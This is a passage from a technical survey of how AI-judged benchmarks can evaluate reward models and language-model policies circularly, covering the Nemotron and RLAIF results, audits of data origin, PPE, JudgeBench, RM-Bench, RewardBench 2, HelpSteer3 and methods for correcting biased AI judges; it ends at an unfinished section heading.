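Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is the most useful of these cases for examining circularity, because people supplied the labels for its reward model. On 1 October 2024 it led all three of the usual AI-judged benchmarks, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, against 79.3 for GPT-4o and 79.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it led GPT-4o by only 0.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. It still ranks fourth, just ahead of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Stanford AIMS Lab's *arena hard*, an independent table of Arena-Hard judgments that includes newer models.

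The model ranked lower with Arena's voters. According to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct* (2024), it had an Arena score of 1267 on 24 October, which put it in ninth place, a good result for an openly released model. It fell to 26th when Arena controlled for style.

One can put the gains on a common scale by converting win rates into Arena points:

$$\Delta = 400 \left[ \log_{10}\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log_{10}\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \right]$$

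where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the win rates against a fixed rival before and after training. The rise from 55.7% to 85.0% on Arena-Hard corresponds to about 260 points, and the rise from 38.1% to 57.6% on AlpacaEval 2 to about 140. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had scored 1228 in PPE's vote a month earlier, which suggests a gain of about 40 points with people. The two Arena scores come from different sets of opponents, so 40 is a rough figure, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more to match either benchmark.

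Some of the difference has causes other than bias. People disagree with one another, which pulls win rates from human votes towards 50%, while a judge that consistently picks the slightly better answer produces extreme ones. Arena-Hard also uses difficult prompts, chosen to widen the gaps between models' scores. The fall from first place to ninth is harder to explain this way, because noise and wider gaps don't change the order of models when there are enough votes.

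The labels can't explain it either, because GPT-4-Turbo had no part in them. Three other causes are plausible. The final checkpoint was chosen partly on GPT-4-Turbo's MT-Bench grades. The policy's answers on MT-Bench were 27% longer than the starting model's, and the drop under style control suggests that presentation helped it with people too. Wang and colleagues also warn that GPT-4-Turbo is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may be unable to recognise where their answers are better.

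A gap between an AI judge's judgements and people's is therefore not enough to show that a policy's training labels are at fault. Interpreting such a gap for an AI-labelled model, such as Zephyr or Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, requires knowing how large it would have been with human labels. The Nemotron results suggest that it could have been considerable.

### Human evaluations of training on AI feedback

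In the 2023 study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues also trained language models with their human-labelled and AI-labelled reward models, and asked people to judge the outputs.

| What people judged | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting policy | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting policy | 63% | 64% |
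| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-labelled policy's answer to the human-labelled policy's 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, roughly a tie. On harmlessness, the AI-labelled policy scored clearly higher than the human-labelled one, and both beat the starting policy's 64%.

People judged the policies trained with AI-labelled reward models about as good as those trained with human-labelled ones, or better, even though the AI-labelled reward models had agreed with held-out human labels 2 to 8 points less often. One reason may be that the human-labelled models were trained and tested on labels from the same pool, an advantage that disappears when new people judge new answers. A reward model can also misjudge many pairs of similarly good answers and still improve a policy on average. Pairwise accuracy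 on human labels is a better guide than accuracy on AI labels, but it too can exaggerate differences that people wouldn't notice in the policies.

AlpacaFarm's results were less favourable to AI labels. People preferred the policy trained on a single GPT-4 prompt's labels to the starting model, but they liked the policy trained on human labels more. Both AlpacaFarm and the Google study show that AI labels can produce a policy people prefer to its starting point, but their results differ on whether human labels do better. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* similarly describes the record for preference labels as mixed, although AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching models to follow instructions. Neither study settles whether human labels are better for current systems, whose labellers are much stronger.

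### The training judge, another judge and people

To separate the effect of shared labels from an AI judge's general tastes, a study has to score the same policy in three ways: with the judge that supplied its training labels, with an unrelated AI judge, and with people. Let $\Delta H$ be the real gain according to people. Suppose AI judges have some tastes in common that people don't share, and that training raises scores by $\Delta c$ through these and by $\Delta u$ through tastes peculiar to the training judge. Then

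$$\Delta J_{\text{train}} = \Delta H + \Delta c + \Delta u, \qquad \Delta J_{\text{other}} = \Delta H + \Delta c$$

The training judge's gain minus the other judge's gain is $\Delta u$, the part due to circular evaluation with one particular judge. The other judge's gain minus people's gain is $\Delta c$, the part that switching to a different AI judge can't remove. These subtractions work only if the three sets of win rates are on comparable scales, which the consistency of AI judges makes doubtful, as the Nemotron figures show.

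Most studies measure only some of these terms. AlpacaFarm's simulated judge showed a gain of ten points where people saw none, but without a second judge one can't separate $\Delta c$ from $\Delta u$. Nemotron had no training judge, so its excess belongs to $\Delta c$, apart from any effect of the choice of checkpoint. The 2025 *Preference Leakage* experiments compared pairs of AI judges, and their average of 5.2% for policies trained on a judge's choices estimates $\Delta u$. Those experiments also included human votes on 100 questions, but only for policies that had imitated a judge's answers, not for those trained on its choices.

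On these figures, $\Delta c$ could well be the larger problem for policies trained on labels alone. The preferences that GPT-4-Turbo shares with other AI judges were enough to put a human-labelled policy first on three benchmarks. The leakage from a judge's choices was small and, on AlpacaEval 2, hard to distinguish from chance. This comparison is rough because the policies, judges and methods all differ.

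The three scores matter just as much for a newer kind of training, in which an AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the grade is the reward. A rubric narrows what the judge may reward, and people can write or check the criteria, but the judge can still accept a confident claim that a criterion has been met. If the same judge then applies similar rubrics in the benchmark, a policy that has learned to make such claims will score well in both training and the benchmark. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, an AI judge graded policies against users' criteria, but no people rated the policies' own answers.

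## Building tests from human labels and checkable answers

A test avoids circular evaluation if its gold labels come from people or from a program that checks answers, and the AI that labelled the training data did not influence them. Few tests meet this condition. Even when people picked the better answer for every item, an AI may have written the answers or removed some of the items, so it makes sense to start with a record of where each item came from.

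### An audit of origin

For every test item, the audit records who wrote the prompt, who wrote each answer, who or what chose the winner, and who or what decided to keep the item. The auditor then makes the same record for the training data and looks for matches. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and the PPE and LLMBar papers all describe their data well enough to fill in such a record.

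| Data | Prompts | Answers | What chose the winner | What filtered the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar GPTInst | Older datasets; GPT-4 wrote the decoy instruction | ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers | Researchers | ChatGPT-based judges, then people |
| PPE, human preferences | Arena users | 20 chat models | Arena users | Random sampling and moderation software |
| PPE, correctness | Five public benchmarks | Four chat models | Answer keys and tests | The share of correct answers |
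| JudgeBench | Three public sources | GPT-4o | Answer keys and tests | GPT-4o-mini |
| RM-Bench | Public benchmarks | Mostly GPT-4o | Answer keys, tests and planted errors | People, for factual chat |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot users | 17 models, none from OpenAI | Contractors | Agreement among the contractors |

Evaluation is circular when the training data and the benchmark match in the winner column. Matches in other columns affect scores in other ways. For example, the Skywork model trained on pairs made by much the same method as GPTInst's.

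The filter column is easy to overlook, but filtering with an AI judge can make an evaluation circular again even when people chose every winner. In the worked example, the judge matches people on 80% of pairs. Suppose people label a benchmark, and its builders then drop every pair on which the judge disagrees with the human label, hoping to remove labelling mistakes. This reverses the ranking of the two reward models. The one trained on AI labels rises from 74% on the full set to 90% on the remaining pairs, while the one trained on human labels stays at 78%.

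Prompts need a separate check for exact and near matches in the training data. After Skywork's developers removed about 5,000 prompts suspected of overlapping with RewardBench, their retrained Gemma model scored 1.5 points lower on Chat Hard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) later scored both versions on prompts that had never been public. On its Focus section, which resembles Chat Hard, the retrained model also scored 1.5 points lower (91.7 against 93.2). Leaked prompts can't explain that drop, so they may not explain the earlier one either.

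Training data that overlaps with one benchmark can also overlap with another. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, as Malik and colleagues point out, so a reward model trained on RewardBench's prompts has probably been trained on many of RM-Bench's too.

Finally, an auditor should measure how well a model could score without reading for content. In RewardBench's maths section, the correct answers put the result in a LaTeX box and the wrong ones put it after a heading, an artefact that Wang and colleagues cite among their reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for such cues with simple predictors that use only surface form. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In some RewardBench data, the builders had kept the chosen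 answer from being the longer one, but this reversed the length cue instead of removing it, and picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

### The crossed design

An audit shows where circularity could arise. Measuring it takes the direct test outlined earlier, in which two otherwise identical reward models learn from AI and human labels for the same pairs, and both then face new pairs with both kinds of gold label. Write $S_{AH}$ for the accuracy of the AI-labelled model on human gold labels, and name the other three scores in the same way. The interaction is the AI-labelled model's lead on the judge's labels minus its lead on people's:

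$$I = (S_{AA} - S_{HA}) - (S_{AH} - S_{HH})$$

With the four scores from the worked example,

$$I = (90 - 66.8) - (74 - 78) = 27.2 \text{ points}$$

If the AI's labels were merely worse than human labels, the model trained on them should do worse on both tests, and the interaction would be close to zero. It would be exactly zero if that model scored 62.8% on the judge's labels and 74% on the human labels, four points behind the human-labelled model on each. But a judge that makes random errors shrinks the gaps between models. A reward model that matches people on 74% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the judge's, would score 64.4% on the judge's labels, which gives an interaction of 1.6 points. So nearly all of the 27.2-point interaction reflects what the AI-labelled model learned about this particular judge.

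Only pairs on which the judge and people disagree affect the result. Where they agree, the two brackets are equal and cancel. Where they disagree, a reward model that sides with one is wrong by the other, so

$$I = 2D\,(a - h)$$

where $D$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree, and $a$ and $h$ are how often the AI-labelled and human-labelled models side with the judge on those pairs. In the example, $2 \times 0.20 \times (0.90 - 0.22) = 0.272$, as before.

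The formula also shows how many pairs the experiment needs. With 1,000 test pairs, only 200 are informative, and the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. That is small enough to detect an effect of 27 points. An effect of five points, about the size of the gap between the Skywork and NVIDIA models, would need a margin of about 2.5 points, which takes two to three thousand pairs. Results also vary between training runs, so each reward model should be trained several times with different random seeds.

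If the same contractors label the training and test pairs, the human-labelled model can learn their habits, which raises the interaction just as it rises when the AI-labelled model learns the judge's habits. New annotators, working under different instructions, should therefore label the test pairs. Adding a test whose gold labels depend on neither the judge nor the annotators also helps.

### PPE's correctness set

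Frick and colleagues built the other half of PPE as such a test, using five public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for short Python programs, and IFEval for following precise instructions. Each comes with a program that marks an answer right or wrong. Four chat models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2) each wrote 32 answers to each of up to 500 prompts per benchmark.

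The team discarded prompts to which a model's answers were all right or all wrong, since those can't show whether a reward model prefers right answers to wrong ones. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. If only one or two of 32 answers to a multiple-choice question are right, the model may have guessed them after nonsensical reasoning. They then sampled up to 128 of the remaining prompts per model and benchmark. The finished set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

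All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, as they do in training, so a reward model can't score well by recognising which answers came from a stronger model. The models made the errors without being asked to.

The main result is a best-of-K curve. For each K from 1 to 32, the reward model picks its favourite from K randomly drawn answers, and the curve shows how often the pick is correct:

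$$\text{score}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw, $\hat{R}$ is the reward model's score, and $g$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt are correct. Picking at random succeeds 30% of the time at every K. A perfect reward model would succeed whenever the draw contained a correct answer, which is 76% of the time at K = 4 and practically always at K = 32. Real curves lie in between, and some fall as K grows, because a larger draw is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 56.5% at the best points of its curves but 46.2% at K = 32. A test with fixed pairs would not show this decline.

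A simpler version of the test uses five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so that prompted AI judges can take it too.

| Scorer (2024) | Accuracy on correctness pairs |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Arena-Hard's judging prompt | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AlpacaEval's judging prompt | 59% |
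| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 46% |

Picking the longer answer was right on 59.8% of Arena votes but does worse than chance on the correctness set. This changes the comparison between Starling-RM-34B, trained on GPT-4 labels, and the human-labelled Nemotron. Starling led by 3.6 points on the votes. On the correctness set, it picks the right answer slightly less often than Nemotron (55.7% against 57.4% on the best-of-K measure), so its lead on the votes evidently didn't come from being better at identifying correct answers.

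### JudgeBench and RM-Bench

JudgeBench applies the same idea to harder questions. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably answer a question will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The 350 resulting pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

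Answer keys and tests decided the winners, but GPT-4o-mini helped filter the answers. Automatic checkers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so the team also had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer and dropped those on which it and the checker disagreed. They inspected the disagreements and found that formatting was the cause. This still matters for a reward model trained on labels from OpenAI's models, but much less than if GPT-4o-mini had judged which answers people would like.

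The choice of GPT-4o to write the answers matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly. When the team built a second set from Claude's own answers, Claude's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (56.6% to 53.9%). An AI tends to miss the errors it makes. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels may miss some of the same errors as GPT-4o, and the shared source would then lower its JudgeBench score.

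Five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64% in the original study, and with 350 pairs, chance could explain most of that spread. Tan and colleagues describe reward models as being on a par with much more powerful AI judges, since the best reward model tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scoring rules favour the reward models. A prompted judge sees each pair in both orders and fails if its verdicts conflict, so random guessing would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best among the prompted judges, at 80.9%.

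RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh an error in a reward model's scores. In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 to the correct explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the right and wrong answers to about 1,330 prompts. For factual chat, they induced it to insert errors, and people checked that the right answers were correct and that the wrong ones contained the errors. They used unit tests to determine which code answers were right, and answer keys for maths. On safety prompts, the right response was to refuse or to help, depending on the request. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed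 with Markdown formatting.

Each prompt therefore yields nine comparisons, which *RM-Bench* sorts into easy, normal and hard. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100%, 50% and 0%, an average of 50%. In 2024 the best average was 70.1%, and a leading Skywork model scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons.

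Malik and colleagues compared ways of building their own factual items and found that wrong answers models had produced naturally were the hardest for reward models to catch. RM-Bench's chat items, which contain planted errors, may therefore overstate how well a reward model detects ordinary mistakes.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues used small edits to test how well seven AI judges could tell whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict, and three unrelated families of models did the editing, checking and judging. The results show that a judge can be very consistent and still miss most of the changes it should detect. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

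None of these tests covers everything people want from an answer. Two correct proofs can differ in clarity, and a story has no answer key for plot or pace. A reward model could do very well on all three tests and still train a policy that people find curt or tedious. In PPE's experiment, correctness also predicted Arena scores less well than human-vote accuracy did. However, when the team controlled those scores for style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly and those with correctness stayed the same. Checkable answers are most useful beside human labels, where they can show whether a higher score on votes comes with more correct answers or only with better presentation.

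### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

*RewardBench 2* extends this approach to requests from ordinary users. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs gathered with users' consent. The team checked them for overlap with 20 common language model evaluations. The check did not cover reward models' training data, although developers could hardly have trained on the unreleased prompts before the benchmark came out.

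In five of the six domains, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right ones similar scores. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

Malik and colleagues also trained some reward models on the Tulu preference mix, which has about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and others on Skywork's mix of about 80,000 pairs. The last column below shows the score with GPT-4o's labels minus the score with Skywork's data, averaged over five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

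| Domain | Items | What decided which answers were right | What people checked | Lead with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed | A sample | +10.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Code that tests the constraint | Every item | −1.0 |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote of model answers; Llama-3.1-8B did the matching | Every item | +0.2 |
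| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, using written rubrics | Every item | −6.8 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers reply to an altered prompt | The method, but not every item | −15.3 |
| Ties | 102 | Lists of right and wrong answers, written with AI help | Every item | −2.3 |

AI judges still influence the labels, most of all in Factuality, which makes up a sixth of the final score. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team built sets of four from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. This kind of filtering can make the evaluation circular again.

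The last column looks like evidence that it did. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a clear advantage only in Factuality, where GPT-4o decided what was right and people checked only a sample. The advantage ranged from 8.5 to 12.9 points across the five starting models. In precise instruction following and mathematics, where code or people made the final decision, the two datasets produced similar results.

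Other explanations are possible because the datasets differ in more than their labels. Skywork's mix includes thousands of safety pairs, which suit the Safety domain, and OffsetBias's off-topic answers, which suit the Focus domain. GPT-4o's labels may also have taught the reward models to spot real factual errors. Factuality results support this, because they predicted better than any other domain's how well reward models picked answers on other tasks, nearly all of which had checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score is also evidence against simple circularity. It had endorsed every gold label in Factuality but scored only 73.3% there as an ordinary judge, so copying its general preferences wouldn't have been enough for a high score. Human fact-checkers could settle the question by relabelling a few hundred Factuality items, including some that the filter removed.

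### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

To test whether the benchmark predicts later performance, the team had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks. The reward models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference, so the 0.87 may not apply to them.

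With PPO, the scores were far less informative. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they trained all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation within this group is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The highest-scoring reward model of the 17, at 72.9, came from a different line and produced a policy that reached only 54.5. Developers can therefore use a low score to rule out a reward model, but can't assume that a high-scoring one will train a good policy. The team advises them to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model.

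These outcomes are mostly scores on tasks with known answers and give little evidence of whether people prefer the policies, so benchmarks of this kind can't replace human labels. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes across the 17 reward models, but the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46 without the three models that the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. Two of those three did terribly on both tests.

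In the paper's revised 2025 results, the best reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Precise instruction following remained the hardest domain, with a best score of 66.3%.

Researchers still used these benchmarks in 2026, sometimes in modified form. *AdaJudge* (2026) tests its reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, develops its judging method on 500 of the other items, and tests on the remaining 1,263, so its averages can't be compared with the 84.1% above.

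### HelpSteer3-Preference as a source of human labels

Testing qualities that no program can check requires human judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from NVIDIA, is a large public dataset of such judgments. Its 40,476 comparisons cover general requests, science and engineering, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from WildChat's public release and from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. To keep OpenAI's text out of the data, Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in each conversation with replies from the 17 models that also supplied the answers being compared.

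More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and annotators for other languages had to be fluent in them. Three to five people independently compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers. They could search the web but not use language models, a rule meant to keep an AI's preferences from influencing the labels.

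For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them, dropping the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement among the remaining ratings is 0.89 by weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Because the filtering removed the ratings and pairs with the most disagreement, this figure describes the finished dataset, not how often people agree. Similar steps had nearly doubled the kappa for NVIDIA's previous dataset. A test built this way has reliable labels but leaves out many of the close calls on which reward models also differ.

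Reward models trained on these labels scored up to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench in 2025, about ten points above the earlier records for reward models. Human labels can evidently lead to good results on tests where no AI's preferences determine which response is better. But the reward models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had led RM-Bench, so the labels may account for only part of the gain.

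The dataset has been public since March 2025, and newer reward models may have trained on it. Anyone who wants to use it as a test has to rule that out or collect new comparisons under the same procedure. The dataset is better suited to the training half of the crossed design, because the human labels already exist. A team would only need to have an AI judge label the same 40,000 pairs and new annotators label a few thousand test pairs.

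## Correcting an AI judge with other judges and a human sample

A test may need thousands of new human labels, so many teams will keep an AI judge to save money. They can use a judge from another company, let several judges vote, change the judge's instructions, or correct its score with a small sample of human labels. Only the human sample reliably removes the judge's bias from the score, and its size still limits the corrected score's precision.

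### A judge from another company

When the same AI has supplied both the training labels and the gold labels, the simplest remedy is to take the gold labels from a different AI. This helps less if the two AIs often make the same mistakes.

In the worked example, the human-labelled reward model matches people on 78% of pairs and the AI-labelled one on 74%, but they match the judge that supplied the training labels on 66.8% and 90%. Suppose a second judge also matches people on 80% of pairs, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between the two judges' errors. The judges then agree on a share $c = 0.68 + 0.32\phi$ of pairs, and the AI-labelled model matches the second judge on $0.9c + 0.1(1-c)$ of them.

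| Correlation between the judges' errors | AI-labelled model, scored by the second judge | Human-labelled model, scored by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.4% | 66.8% |
| 0.21 | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| 0.44 | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| 1 (the same judge) | 90% | 66.8% |

The second judge ranks the models correctly only if the correlation is below about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues' average for ten AI judges is 0.21, and a study of nine judges on RewardBench gives 0.44. At 0.44, switching judges cuts the AI-labelled model's undeserved lead from 23 points to 9.

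The table is somewhat too pessimistic, because a real human-labelled model would share some errors with the second judge too. If the correlation between their errors were also 0.21, the model would rank first in the second row and trail by only two points in the third. A different judge is worth having, but nobody can tell from the AI verdicts alone whether it has corrected the ranking.

### Nine judges, two votes

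If nine judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far real judges fall short of this. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the test items came from three datasets on inference between sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct. The panel also judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

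For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, then put the average $\bar\phi$ into a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally noisy. With $\bar\phi = 0$, nine judges give nine effective votes. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

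| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel's accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column already accounts for some items being harder than others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed on a label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

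Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. On MNLI, two judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 that seven of the nine judges provide on average. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also weighted the votes by accuracy and estimated each judge's error rates from the votes themselves, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

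Comparing a panel with the best judge understates the panel's value, because a team needs gold labels to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points, so a team with no human labels is safer with a panel than with a judge picked at random. Human errors are correlated too, because many people find the same items confusing. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges provide.

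In circular evaluation, a panel reduces the influence of any preference that only the training judge has, provided the panel excludes that judge and closely related models. But a panel, like a single new judge, can't correct for a preference that all the judges share. Kohli's tasks mostly have a right answer, so the results don't show how similar the judges' preferences are on open-ended questions.

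### A legal benchmark that three other AIs relabelled

Another way to use several judges is to check one judge's labels against the others'. Franzone, Noël and colleagues did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), for a benchmark in which one AI had labelled both the training and the test data. They wanted reward models that prefer an answer supported by the legal texts supplied with the question, or an admission of ignorance when those texts don't contain the answer.

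They took 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and paired each with six sets of passages, three that included the passage with the answer and three that left it out. Four language models wrote 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each response for whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether that answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 pairs, with 940 for training, 156 for the final test and the rest for development. An audit of the labels' origin would flag this data because the same AI helped decide the winners in both the training and test pairs.

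Three AIs from other companies then relabelled all 2,400 answers, and the team rebuilt the pairs with the same rule. On the test set, 148 of the 156 pairs (94.9%) kept the same winner. Over the whole dataset, 91.7% did, and only 15 pairs reversed.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of the pairs were easy to judge. In 138 of the 156 test pairs, one model had answered and the other had abstained, and any competent reader can tell "the provided context is insufficient" from an answer. The full dataset has 957 such pairs, and 99.8% of them kept their winner after relabelling. Nearly all of the 101 pairs that changed must therefore be among the 263 that depended on support, correctness or completeness, and only about 62% of those 263 kept their winner. The relabelling thus shows that the AIs agree about which model abstained but often disagree about which of two attempted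 answers is better.

The AIs' agreement also can't test the rule that converts labels into winners. When the passages contain the answer, the rule ranks any attempt above an abstention, even an attempt that gets the law wrong. A lawyer might well prefer the abstention, but all four AIs would still produce the same winner because they only assign the labels, and the rule determines the winner.

The rate of agreement between two judges sets an upper limit on their average accuracy but no useful lower limit. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, one of them must be wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy can't exceed 97.5%. On the other 95%, they could both be right or both be wrong. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among AI judges doesn't replace validation by legal experts, and they recommend having experts check a representative sample.

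### Changing the judge's instructions or its scores

A team may prefer to repair the judge it has. Li and colleagues, whose main experiments measured preference leakage by comparing AI judges with one another, also tested five remedies against human verdicts. They collected pairs that people had labelled in which at least one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. For each remedy they calculated an "error bias":

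$$\text{error bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people pick other})}{N(\text{people pick other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people pick target})}{N(\text{people pick target})}$$

The target is the answer that the judge may favour. Suppose people preferred the other answer in 200 pairs, and the judge wrongly picked the target in 60 of them (30%). In another 200 pairs, people preferred the target, and the judge wrongly picked the other answer in 24 (12%). The error bias is the difference between the two rates, 18 points. An error bias of zero means only that the judge errs at the same rate in both directions, so a judge that tossed a coin would have no error bias.

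| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A prompt that warns the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| One overall correction, estimated from held-out data | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts, estimated from similar held-out data | 7.3 |

The warning made no real difference. This fits the earlier finding that judges can't reliably recognise their own students' answers, since a judge can't correct for a preference it doesn't detect. The last remedy, contextual calibration, worked much better than the rest. It estimates how much the judge favours the target in similar cases and adjusts the verdict by that amount. Applying the same adjustment to every verdict did slightly worse than no correction, possibly because the judge's bias varies with the kind of question.

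Li and colleagues report neither the number of pairs nor margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also describe the pairs in two different ways, first as including an answer from a GPT-4 student, then as containing GPT-4's own answer and a student's. If the second description is correct, the measure would mix preference leakage with ordinary self-preference.

In another experiment, a small language model rewrote the students' answers to remove traces of style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. Removing style lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For LLaMA and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. However, paraphrasing had not reduced the error bias, so a remedy can bring two AI judges' judgments closer together without bringing either judge's closer to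 those of people.

Results also vary between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several such strategies on 400 MT-Bench items with five judges. The best strategy improved a Claude model's results by 11.5 points, but the gains for GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. A team therefore needs human labels to find out whether a published remedy works on its own judge.

### Adding a human sample to the judge's score

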